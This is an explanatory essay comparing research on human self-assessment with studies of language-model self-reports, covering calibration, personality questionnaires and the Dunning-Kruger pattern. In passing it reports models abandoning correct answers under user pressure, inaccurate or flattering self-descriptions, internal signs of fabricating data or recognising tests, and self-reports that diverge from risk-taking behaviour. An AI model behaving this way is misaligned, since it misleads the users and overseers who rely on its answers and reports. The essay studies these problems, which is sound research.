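# What research on human self-assessment implies for reading AI introspective reports

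## Human self-ratings and AI self-reports

A self-report is a statement by a person or language model about its own abilities, tendencies, reasons or present state. Psychologists have compared people's self-reports with independent evidence for decades. Researchers now do the same with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce fluent descriptions of themselves whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

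In *Strangers to Themselves*, for example, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, how often it would drop a correct answer when a user insisted on a different one. The model had to reply with a number out of 100, and it answered 0 for every academic subject.

To check that 0, Blandfort and Pawar gave the model multiple-choice exam questions, 20 per subject, insisted after each answer that another option was correct, and counted how many of its correct answers it gave up. The share varied by subject, so a uniform 0 could not have shown where the model is weak. They also asked the self-report question about "a capable AI assistant" instead of "you". The answer was again 0, which makes it doubtful that the original answer had much to do with Llama in particular.

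Other researchers have measured the same behaviour, and their results vary with the model and the question. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models reversed correct judgments 13% to 27.5% of the time after a user asserted something false. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, compared sixty models and found that newer ones give way less. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models almost always stood by facts they could check easily, but gave way more on puzzles where refuting the user took more work. The same answer of 0 may therefore be about right for a recent model on plain facts and badly wrong for an older one on a hard puzzle. Readers need an independent measure, which researchers call a criterion, of the same model on the same sort of question before they can believe the report.

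### Four kinds of report

A student who expects 70% in tomorrow's exam is reporting an ability, and so is a model that gives itself a 90% chance of answering a question correctly. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes this kind of prediction among the nine tasks it sets for language models. Ability reports are the easiest to check, because they can be compared with a mark or an answer key. But predicting your score requires knowing both what you would answer and whether that answer is right. A model could predict its own replies perfectly and still misjudge its chemistry score because it doesn't know chemistry.

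"I usually give in when people argue with me" reports a tendency, and Llama's 0 is the same kind of statement. The criterion is a rate over many occasions. That is tedious to collect for a person and cheap for a model, since anyone can run the model again. Zeng and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.7 a small programming exercise and asked how likely its solution was to call any of a list of common built-in functions. It said 92%. In five actual attempts it did so once. Five is a small sample, but a true rate of 92% would produce a result that low only about once in five thousand tries. (They picked the case to illustrate a failure, so it is no guide to how common such failures are.)

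Some tendencies can't be naturally counted, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' writing to check what the models said about their own manner. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), every model rated itself below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, yet most leaned towards the impulsive choice in over half of the test scenarios. The size of this apparent mismatch is unclear because a rating of 3 out of 7 is not a frequency and can't be compared exactly with 50%.

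Reasons are harder to check. If a manager says she hired a candidate for his experience, you would want to rerun the decision with the same candidate, less experienced, and see whether she still hires him. Nobody can do that with one manager and one decision. Experimenters can do it with a model by changing the supposed cause, leaving the rest of the prompt alone and seeing whether the answer changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests models' explanations with such counterfactual experiments. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school maths problem whose answer was 623. When a short misleading statement was added to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine trials out of ten and Gemini in all ten. Both models answered no when asked whether the addition would change their answer.

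The last kind of self-report describes a present internal state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as the human example. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while everyone else has to rely on your face, your words or a physiological measurement. A model's counterpart might be Claude 4's reply, quoted in Scientific American, when someone asked whether it was conscious: "I find myself genuinely uncertain about this."

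Whether there is a criterion for checking a report like that depends on the state it describes. Experimenters know a model's sampling temperature exactly because they set it, and it controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. They can also plant a state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses concept injection, in which experimenters add a pattern representing a known concept to the model's internal activity and then ask whether it notices anything. There is no agreed criterion for consciousness or feeling, so nobody can currently score Claude's reply as true or false.

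### Tracking, bias and calibration

Reports can depart from a criterion in separate ways, and treating these as the same causes much confusion. Tracking is how well the reports rise and fall with the criterion. Researchers usually measure it with a correlation, r, which is 1 when reports plotted against the criterion lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Bias is the average of report minus criterion. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model predicts its score in five subjects and then takes a test in each, all with the same number of questions.

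| Subject | Predicted % correct | Actual % correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 55 | 35 | +20 |
| Chemistry | 65 | 45 | +20 |
| History | 75 | 55 | +20 |
| Algebra | 85 | 65 | +20 |
| Geography | 95 | 75 | +20 |

Here r is 1 and the bias is +20 points. Every prediction is wrong, and the set is still very useful. It puts the subjects in the right order, and once somebody has measured the offset, subtracting 20 repairs the lot. Now keep the actual scores and change the predictions:

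| Subject | Predicted % correct | Actual % correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 70 | 35 | +35 |
| Chemistry | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| History | 45 | 55 | −10 |
| Algebra | 60 | 65 | −5 |
| Geography | 60 | 75 | −15 |

The predictions and the scores both average 55, so the bias is zero, but the correlation (r) is also zero. These reports would help someone who only wants the overall score. They are useless for deciding which subject to hand over to the model, and subtracting a constant from the predictions wouldn't change that.

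A reporter is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right at every confidence level. For example, answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. If the predictions above are read as confidence in each answer, both sets are poorly calibrated. In the second table, answers given at 70% are right only 35% of the time, although the average is perfect. A model that gave 55% confidence before every question would be perfectly calibrated on these tests, but its predictions would not show which answers to doubt.

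The same problem affects real scoring. If editing the prompt changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases, a model that always predicts no change is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore score each model by how far it beats a baseline that uses only the overall rate of change. Real data also show regression to the mean, so cases that are extreme on one measure look less extreme on another even when nobody is misjudging anything.

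People's self-ratings and models' self-reports both track measured results weakly and are biased. Dunning, Heath and Suls (2004), in *Flawed Self-Assessment*, reviewed the human evidence and called the correlation between self-rated skill and performance "moderate to meager" in many domains. They also found that people overrate themselves on average. Blandfort and Pawar compared direct self-reports with measured rates across nine behavioural tests and twelve model entries (some models were entered twice, with and without extended reasoning). They found a mean r of +0.04, and the self-reports averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates. Most of those tests measured misbehaviour, for which a lower self-report is more flattering.

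### How a language model comes to describe itself

Developers train these systems in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Much of this text is people talking about themselves, including what they want and why they did something, and some of it is about real and fictional AI systems. To continue such text well, the network has to model whoever is speaking. Post-training then adjusts the network to reply as a helpful, accurate and polite assistant would. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the result as a character, "the Assistant", that the network has learned to play, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

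AI self-reports sometimes show traces of the human writing that models are trained on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody mistakes the claim about the blazer for introspection, because it is plainly false. A statement like "I feel unsure about this one" comes from the same training but is much harder to dismiss, because it might be true.

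Developers also make choices about how a model describes itself. Marks and colleagues list several options for talk of emotions: train the model to say it has none, train in whatever expression users like best, interfere as little as possible, or supply a stock reply that the question is unsettled. A model's statement "I don't have feelings" may therefore reflect a decision by its developer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, acknowledges that the company inevitably shapes Claude's self-perception. It also asks Claude to try to predict its own behaviour accurately, which is sensible, but the request doesn't give Claude the information it needs to do so.

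None of this shows where a particular report comes from. A report counts as introspective here only if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Lindsey's counterexample is a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model". It learned the phrase in training and need not have inspected anything to use it. A model can also draw conclusions about itself from its earlier replies in a conversation, as any reader could. Because the training text is full of people introspecting, all these sources produce the same kind of sentence, and further conversation won't show which one a report came from.

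Blandfort and Pawar think the generic route explains most of their results. Text about AI assistants gives every model much the same picture of how assistants behave, and nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. This explanation is plausible for reports about tendencies, but it can't fully account for reports about internal states. The most capable models Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named an injected concept only about 20% of the time under the best settings, but those successes show that some reports do depend on internal states.

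### How models differ from people

A person who says "I usually give in" can remember giving in. By default, a language model has no record of its other conversations, so unless someone supplies one, its statement about what it usually does isn't based on memories of past behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured behaviour in other situations, the mean correlation rose from +0.04 to +0.19.

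A model can also run as many copies at once. This helps measurement, because experimenters can put the same question to a thousand copies that haven't seen it before, whereas a person can answer it for the first time only once. It also makes it less clear what "I" refers to. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event and that no lasting subject connects them. A model's self-description is therefore like a fictional character's diary, which may be rich in detail without anyone introspecting. If this argument is right, it counts against calling such reports introspection. The reports can still be accurate or inaccurate about how the system will behave, which is what readers want to know for most practical purposes.

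People may rate themselves too highly to protect their self-esteem. No one has shown that models have self-esteem to protect, yet on the six of Blandfort and Pawar's tests where a high rate meant harm, models' answers about themselves were 15 points lower than their answers about AI agents in general. A flattering bias can evidently arise without vanity. Training models to have an agreeable character may be one cause, and Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that its commercial incentives might affect the traits it brings out.

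The largest practical difference is that experimenters can record a model's internal activity, alter it and run the same conversation again, which no psychologist can do with a volunteer. Anthropic has described a method for reading some of what Claude represents internally but does not say, and has used it to find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested or that it was deliberately fabricating data. Self-reports are often the best available evidence about a person's private states, but a model's self-report is one source among several, at least for researchers with access to its internals.

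### Who relies on these reports

Doctors, teachers and employers all rely on what people say about themselves. Dunning and colleagues describe the harm this causes in each setting. For example, patients misdiagnose themselves, and overconfident chief executives make acquisitions that lower their company's share price.

For AI, the demand for self-reports comes partly from developers. Tests of long tasks, in which a model uses tools and deals with several parties, are expensive to build and hard to score, so developers are tempted to ask the model what it would do. A developer deciding whether a model misbehaves rarely enough to release needs an accurate estimate of how often it misbehaves, and a bias of 19 points in the flattering direction could lead to the wrong decision. Evaluators choosing which situations to test first, or a user with time to check only two of ten answers, can tolerate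 bias if the self-reports rank the situations or answers accurately.

Anthropic has also committed to interviewing models before it retires them and to recording any preferences they express about how it develops and deploys their successors. Much of what a model says in such an interview cannot be checked against a test score or an observed rate.

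## Checking how well self-ratings track performance and behaviour

In thousands of studies, researchers have asked people to rate one of their own abilities and compared the rating with a test score, a grade or a supervisor's opinion. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of such studies (a meta-analysis averages the results of many studies). The mean correlation between self-rating and performance was r = .29. Twenty-one of the 22 correlations were between .09 and .39, with the lowest for nonverbal skills, such as judging from people's manner whether they are lying. The other correlation, for language competence, was .63.

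The average has changed little in decades. Mabe and West's 1982 review, which is one of the 22, found the same .29 across 55 studies. Its 267 separate correlations had a standard deviation of .25, so a single study's result can be far from the average. If those correlations were roughly normally distributed, about one in eight was negative. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, another meta-analysis, reports an average of .32.

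The .63 correlation for language is less reliable because it rests on about 2,500 people. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* covers more than 68,500 and finds a correlation of .466. Language learners probably judge their own ability more accurately than most people do in most areas, but .47 is a safer estimate than .63.

### What a correlation of .29 is worth

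Squaring r gives the share of the variation in performance that goes along with variation in self-ratings, which here is about 8%. For something more concrete, pick two people at random and ask how often the one with the higher self-rating is also the better performer. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, the answer is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see where this comes from, subtract one person's self-rating from the other's, and do the same with their performance. The two differences have the same correlation r as the original scores, and the formula gives the chance that they have the same sign. At r = 0 that chance is 50%, and at r = 1 it is 100%.

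| r | Share of variance | Chance that the higher self-rater performs better | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| .09 | 1% | 53% | Nonverbal skills |
| .29 | 8% | 59% | Mean of the 22 meta-analyses |
| .47 | 22% | 66% | Language, larger meta-analysis |
| .63 | 40% | 72% | Language, smaller meta-analysis |

An employer who chose between pairs of applicants using only their self-ratings would pick the better one 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. That provides some benefit over many hires but very little for a single hire.

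The correlations are low partly because the criteria contain measurement error. A supervisor's rating, for example, includes random errors that an employee couldn't predict even with perfect self-knowledge. Ten of the meta-analyses reported results with and without a statistical correction for measurement error, and the correction raised their average correlation from .27 to .35. So people know themselves only a little better than the correlation of .29 suggests.

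### When people judge themselves better

Self-ratings track performance better when the question is specific, and this finding has the best support of the conditions that Zell and Krizan examined. In the seven meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, specific self-ratings correlated .28 with performance and broad ones correlated .18. For example, someone's rating of their free-throw shooting should predict their free throws better than their rating of their basketball ability, and much better than their rating of their athleticism.

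There are two reasons to expect this. A specific question is about the same thing the test measures. It also leaves less room for a convenient definition, whereas people asked simply whether they are athletic can think of the sports they are good at and forget the others. Krizan told Carrier Management (2014), a trade publication, that specific criteria improve self-insight by limiting how people can interpret the ability.

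The evidence on the other conditions is weaker than it looks in the paper's summary. Self-ratings correlated .30 with objectively scored tests and .22 with subjective judgments such as supervisors' ratings. But each figure comes from only four meta-analyses, and the four for objective tests include the .63 correlation for language. The other three average about .19, which is no higher than the .22 for subjective judgments.

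The correlation between self-ratings and performance averaged .32 for simple tasks and .20 for complex ones, based on two meta-analyses. The correlation for simple tasks was .53 in one and .10 in the other, which is lower than the correlation for complex tasks in either. The two therefore conflict on whether self-ratings track performance better on simple tasks. The average was slightly higher for familiar tasks than for unfamiliar ones (.32 against .26), also based on two meta-analyses. Zell and Krizan note that they compared averages without testing whether the differences were statistically significant.

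They attribute the large differences between domains to feedback, though they did not test this directly. The explanation is plausible, since language learners constantly find out whether others have understood them, while people who think they can spot a liar rarely learn whether they were right. Merely doing the task doesn't seem to be enough, because self-ratings made after a test were hardly more accurate than those made before it (.29 against .27). Language models usually don't get feedback on their work, at least not in a form they can consult later. The models Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted their own behaviour somewhat better after they were given measurements of it.

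### Personality questionnaires for language models

Much of the research on models has instead started with about the broadest questions available. The standard test is the Big Five questionnaire, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate how much they agree with general descriptions of themselves, such as being cautious. Models readily complete these questionnaires, and the resulting profiles look sensible.

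In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the profiles predict behaviour. They first compared six models before and after post-training. Afterwards, the models' answers varied less from run to run, and their traits correlated much as people's do, with models that reported more conscientiousness also reporting more self-control. These results were encouraging, but they came only from questionnaires.

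They then gave 12 trained models tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with a reward for each good card and a penalty for a bad one. In a test of conformity, it answered a moral dilemma, then was given the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Each model did every task 27 times, across different system prompts (standing instructions) and sampling temperatures, with repeats.

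Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts. Guessing the direction would give 50%. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, at 82%.

Self-ratings and behaviour also diverged when a model was told to play an agreeable character. Its questionnaire answers became much more agreeable, but its tendency to give in to the user changed little and inconsistently.

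This test is harsh in one respect, because each model's figures depend on differences among its own runs, and changing the temperature or the system prompt may not alter its personality much, if it has one. If a model is about equally bold in every run, its self-ratings have no variation in boldness to track. Comparing models with one another would be fairer, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale.

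The researchers analysed 27,803 published records of 80 models doing real tasks as agents, such as writing software and using tools. They used the models' actions and wording to identify six traits on which models differ consistently, such as how regularly a model states a plan before acting. These traits hardly correlated with the models' Big Five scores. The correlations averaged .11, ignoring sign, and unrelated numbers for that many models would give about .1 by chance.

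Conscientiousness correlated .12 with planning, and extraversion correlated .07 with a trait that Zhao and colleagues call energetic. That trait is a somewhat doubtful counterpart to extraversion, though, because models score high on it mostly by narrating their own checking with remarks like "Great, I can see".

Personality questionnaires don't predict people's behaviour very well either, which makes results like these less damning. Zhao and colleagues put the human correlation at around .30 for matched behaviours, and other researchers say it rarely exceeds .20 for specific behaviours. A model with the self-knowledge of an ordinary person would also do poorly on this test, though its correlation should be above zero.

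### Are the human trait words to blame?

Perhaps "extraversion" doesn't describe anything a chatbot does. A model could be able to report accurately that it adds too many disclaimers, but a Big Five questionnaire has no item about that.

Contreras tested this by writing 300 questionnaire items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily and offering help nobody asked for. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and the 100 items that fitted best became the final questionnaire. It is excellent by the usual internal standards: items meant to measure the same thing agree closely, and the five groups reappear when one half of the data is checked against the other.

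Across the five scales, the models' self-reports still correlated only .09 on average with human ratings of their replies (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Unreliable ratings can't explain this weak correlation, because the ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of at least .55 on every scale.

Guardedness is the most telling case. Raters were more consistent about it than about any other trait, so models evidently differ in how guarded they are, yet the correlation between self-reports and the raters' scores was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

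Verbosity did better, at .40, but this may be luck, because with only 25 models the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70. The self-reports also correlated only .12 with the number of words the models wrote, so the .40 doesn't reflect verbosity in the plain sense.

Contreras also had other language models rate the replies, which is a common way to save money. On responsiveness, which is roughly how helpful and engaged a model is, self-reports correlated .53 with the model judges' ratings and only .18 with people's. Anyone relying on the model judges would have concluded that self-reports of helpfulness work fairly well. The sample is small, and it isn't clear why the models agree with each other, but the gap is a good reason to check self-reports against human ratings or simple counts where possible.

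So changing the vocabulary didn't help much. However, the new items still asked about general tendencies ("I tend to"), and a model may not have very definite general tendencies. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), questionnaire scores differed from measured behaviour by 22.7 percentage points on average. But the same tendency also varied depending on whether the model was making its own decision, giving advice or carrying out a task, with an average gap of 23.4 points between the highest and lowest setting. A single answer to "are you impulsive?" therefore couldn't match the model's behaviour in every setting.

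*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* matches its self-report questions to behaviour more closely. Its statements are about giving advice, for example that a person should be "future oriented", and each has its own set of scenarios in which a user asks for that kind of advice. For example, a user might be deciding whether to put savings into a pension or spend them on a year of travel. The researchers collected 20 replies to each of 2,262 scenarios from each of 25 models. For the comparison with self-reports, they kept only scenarios on which people disagreed, because a model that generally favours caution might reasonably not do so where caution is obviously wrong.

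Even so, the models that agreed most with statements about a trait often weren't the ones that showed it most in their advice. Within individual models, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with advice that followed it less. The paper shows these results in graphs and gives no correlations, so they can't be ranked against those of the other studies.

One weakness is that the models had to choose one option and answer in at most two sentences. Without these limits, most would have said that both options had merit. A model that endorses long-term thinking in general but picks the year of travel when forced to choose hasn't misdescribed itself very badly.

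### Asking about a specific behaviour

Several of the researchers who reported the personality illusion later tested whether their questions had been too broad. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. According to this psychological theory, the best guide to what people will do is their intention to do that particular thing, so the questions name the action and the situation. Instead of asking whether the model is cautious, the researchers ask how far it agrees that "in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate about .47 with behaviour.

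They tested 11 models on four tasks much like the earlier ones. In one version, the model answered the questions and then did the task in the same conversation, so its answers were still in its context. In the other, it did the task in a new conversation without the questions. They didn't tell the model to act in line with its answers. The correlations were calculated separately for each model, over about 54 runs with different settings and questions, and then averaged across models. The last column shows whether behaviour stayed the same between the two versions.

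| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation (r) | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations (r) | Behaviour in one version against the other (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +.67 | +.53 | +.45 |
| Giving in to the user | +.47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk in the card game | +.22 | +.12 | +.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 | +.98 |

Within one conversation, task-specific self-ratings correlate with behaviour at an average of .40 across the first three tasks, which is in the range found for people. The best Big Five traits correlate at only .06 or .07 on the same tasks. Both sets of questions were asked in the same conversation as the tasks, so the gap is due to how specific the questions were.

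In the fourth task, runs where a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped answers. People who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, so Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this result and count it as agreeing with the theory. But it would mislead anyone who took the stated intention as a sign of less biased answers. Including this task lowers the average correlation from .40 to .25.

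The .40 measures how well self-ratings track differences in behaviour between runs of the same model. Zell and Krizan's .29 measures how well they track differences in performance between people, and Contreras's .09 measures how well they track differences in behaviour between models. A buyer therefore can't use the .40 to judge which of two models is more careful, and although it is higher than the .29, it doesn't show that models know themselves better than people do.

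### Why agreement within a conversation may mean little

Giving in to the user is the behaviour most users would want to know about, but its correlation with self-ratings fell from .47 to about zero when the task took place in a separate conversation.

This probably happens because a language model bases each reply on everything in the conversation so far. If the conversation already contains its statement that it intends to keep its own view, then keeping that view is the natural way to continue the text. The questionnaire has a similar effect. Each version asked about one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just read about. The self-report then acts as a mild instruction, so even when it matches the model's later behaviour, it doesn't show how the model would have behaved without it.

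The collapse came mostly from changes in the models' behaviour rather than in their questionnaire answers. Kocielnik and colleagues compared both across the two versions. When the questionnaire was taken out of the conversation, models' self-reports about giving in stayed fairly similar (r = .59), but their behaviour in one version was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. In Qwen 235B the behaviour nearly reversed, with a correlation of −.96 between the two versions.

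This can happen in people too. Zell and Krizan mention that someone who has just rated themselves highly may try harder to live up to the rating. But a person remembers the rating after the session ends, while a model without a memory feature is affected only as long as the text of the rating remains in its context.

The correlation for honesty about confidence held up much better in a new conversation, probably because that behaviour depends less on what the conversation contains. A correlation that persists in a new conversation is therefore some evidence of a real link between what a model reports and what it does. It doesn't prove that the model introspected, since the same training could have shaped the report and the behaviour separately.

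With all the tasks pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Results from a shared conversation would not have identified these two models. For example, Haiku scored .75 and Qwen 235B scored .72 in a shared conversation, but in separate conversations Haiku scored .65 and Qwen scored −.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent, but none of the nine models that had failed went on to pass.

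*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found a similar separation inside models. Patterns like those used in concept injection can also steer how a model responds. The patterns that changed what models said about risk were largely different from those that changed how much risk they took. Patterns built from descriptions of a trait changed the self-report but almost never the behaviour. A model can therefore be made to describe itself as careful while it continues to take risks, which is a concern for anyone who plans to audit models by interviewing them.

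### How much specific questions help on their own

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly realistic test of whether any match remains between self-reports and behaviour when a specific question is asked in one conversation and the behaviour is measured in others. The researchers asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about 23 working habits, such as when they ask the user questions and what they do when they can't meet all of a user's requirements. They then compared each choice with what the model had most often done on 86 everyday tasks, which it had carried out three times each.

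The choices matched 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% for random picking, which is about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect. A few of the mismatches will be scoring errors, since the model that labelled the behaviour agreed with human labellers in only about 84% of cases. But someone who knew how AI assistants usually behave might also beat random picking without knowing anything about the model being tested.

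The models varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra was right about 16 of its 23 habits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 8, roughly what guessing would give. Yet Haiku 4.5 was one of only two models whose self-reports held up across separate conversations in the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so they don't contradict each other. They do suggest that a model's good record of reporting on one kind of behaviour is no reason to trust its reports on another.

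### Asking and checking in practice

It is best to ask a model about the specific behaviour of interest, in the situation where it will matter, and to check the answer in a separate session. Suppose a company wants to use a model to handle refunds. Asking it "Are you careful?" is nearly useless. A better question is "If a customer leaves out the order number, in how many cases out of 20 would you ask for it before doing anything else?" This question specifies an action and a setting, and the company can compare the model's answer with a count of how often it actually asks.

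An evaluator can get the count by starting 20 new conversations that contain the customer's message and the instructions the model will have in real use, but not the question or its answer. Any memory feature that could carry the answer across should be off. The evaluator should then repeat this for a dozen or so other situations. A single situation can show that the model's estimate is too high or too low, but only a range of situations can show whether its estimates distinguish those where it is careful from those where it isn't.

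If a model's answers about itself match its behaviour only when both are in the same conversation, the self-report is best treated as part of the prompt. It may still be useful. A company could permanently include the statement of intent in the model's instructions and test the model with it there. The company should then rely on the test result, and would need to repeat the test whenever the instructions change.

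## Separating overconfident low performers from statistical artifacts

When self-ratings track performance only weakly, low scorers will look more overconfident than high scorers, even if everyone has equally good insight into themselves. This complicates a well-known finding in psychology, that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most. The popular explanation is that they lack the skill to recognize how badly they did. Researchers have now reported the same finding in language models, so it is worth working out how much of it needs a psychological explanation.

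### The original experiments

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) ran four studies with Cornell University undergraduates. In one, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were and were scored on how closely they agreed with professional comedians. In another, 45 students answered 20 logic questions like those on law school admission tests. In a third, 84 students took a 20-question grammar test. In the fourth, 140 students worked on ten puzzles. For each puzzle, they saw four cards and a rule, and had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule.

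The students guessed their percentile, roughly the percentage of their fellow students they had outscored. Kruger and Dunning then divided the students into quarters by score and plotted each quarter's average guess next to its actual average percentile. The table gives the guesses about test performance for the bottom and top quarters.

| Test | Bottom quarter, actual | Bottom quarter, guess | Top quarter, actual | Top quarter, guess |
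|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

In the humour study, participants rated only their general ability to recognise what is funny. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile and rated themselves at the 58th.

Misjudging other people can't be the whole explanation, because low scorers also overestimated how many questions they had got right. The bottom quarter on the card puzzles thought they had solved 5.5 out of ten but had solved 0.3.

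Kruger and Dunning's explanation is the dual-burden account. You need the same knowledge of grammar to write a correct sentence as to see that a sentence is incorrect, so someone who lacks it will make mistakes and fail to spot them. This alone doesn't explain overconfidence, because a person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones might simply feel unsure. Kruger and Dunning argue that people choose whatever seems most reasonable to them, so they assume they have done well unless they notice a problem.

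They tested this account some weeks after the grammar test by asking the top and bottom quarters to mark five other students' papers. The top quarter's marks correlated .66 with the true scores, compared with .37 for the bottom quarter. Seeing the papers led the top students to raise their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom students did not lower theirs.

In the card-puzzle study, half the students then got a short lesson in the logic behind the puzzles, and the rest did an unrelated task. All the students then reviewed their own answers. Low scorers who had taken the lesson lowered their estimate of how many answers they had right from 5.3 to 1.0, and their guessed percentile from 51 to 32. Low scorers without the lesson raised their estimate from 5.8 to 6.3.

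The lesson clearly helped people see their mistakes. But teaching someone the rule just before they re-mark their own paper is close to giving them the answer key, which would improve anyone's self-assessment. The experiment therefore supports the claim that you need some skill to recognise errors, but it doesn't measure how much of the original gap came from lacking that skill.

The Dunning-Kruger pattern is the shape of the plot, and the dual-burden account is one explanation of it. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that the usual plot has this shape.

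### What the plot looks like when everyone has equal insight

Suppose performance and self-placement are both normally distributed, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at r = .29, the average Zell and Krizan found across many kinds of ability. Suppose also that the relation is the same at every skill level, so that low performers are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else.

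People in the bottom quarter perform, on average, 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. Because self-placement and performance correlate at .29, their self-placements average only .29 × 1.27 = 0.37 standard deviations below the mean. This is regression to the mean, which occurs whenever the correlation is below 1.

The expected self-placement of someone whose performance is z, as a percentile, is

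Φ((rz + b) / √(2 − r²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x, and b is an upward shift that is the same for everyone. The 2 − r² arises because a percentile compares one person with a randomly chosen other person. Self-placements among people with the same performance have a variance of 1 − r², and the randomly chosen person adds a variance of 1.

Averaging this over each quarter gives the following percentiles. The last column uses a shift of 0.4 standard deviations to represent the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above the average peer.

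| Quarter by performance | Actual percentile | Self-placement, no shift | Self-placement, shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 40 | 51 |
| Second | 37.5 | 47 | 59 |
| Third | 62.5 | 53 | 64 |
| Top | 87.5 | 60 | 71 |

With no shift, the bottom quarter places itself about 27 points too high and the top quarter about 27 points too low. With the shift, the bottom quarter places itself 38 points too high and the top quarter only about 17 too low. The plot now looks much like the published one, even though everyone in this model has equal insight.

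The asymmetry was Kruger and Dunning's main argument against this explanation. They acknowledged in the paper that regression to the mean would make low scorers overestimate themselves. But they reasoned that regression alone would produce equal errors at the top and the bottom, whereas the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large. That argument works against regression alone, but not against regression combined with a general tendency to rate oneself highly.

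The model can also be checked against their own data. In the grammar study, students' guessed rank correlated .19 with their actual scores, and the average guess was the 68th percentile. From those two numbers, the model predicts an average guess at the 62nd percentile for the bottom quarter and the 74th for the top quarter. The students' actual guesses averaged the 61st and 70th.

The model does less well on the card puzzles. It predicts guesses of 47 for the bottom quarter and 75 for the top quarter, while the students' actual guesses were 53 and 79. The scores were far from normally distributed, since the bottom quarter solved almost nothing and everyone in the top quarter got full marks. Even so, the model accounts for about 34 of the 40 points by which the bottom quarter overestimated itself.

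The plot would look roughly the same whether or not low performers had normal insight, so it is poor evidence either way.

### Why using one test twice makes it worse

The original studies used the same test score to sort students into quarters and to measure how far off each student's guess about their own performance was. McIntosh and Della Sala call this double dipping in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, published in The Psychologist. Test scores depend partly on luck. Bad luck lowers a student's score, which makes the student more likely to land in the bottom quarter and also makes their guess look more inflated.

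For example, suppose that luck accounts for half the variation in scores, so that scores on two equivalent exams correlate at .5. Students in the bottom quarter on the first exam average the 12.5th percentile on that exam and about the 32nd on the second. If they predict the 51st percentile both times, they overestimate themselves by 38 points on the first exam and 19 on the second. The gap shrinks only because their luck is worse than average on the first exam and average on the second.

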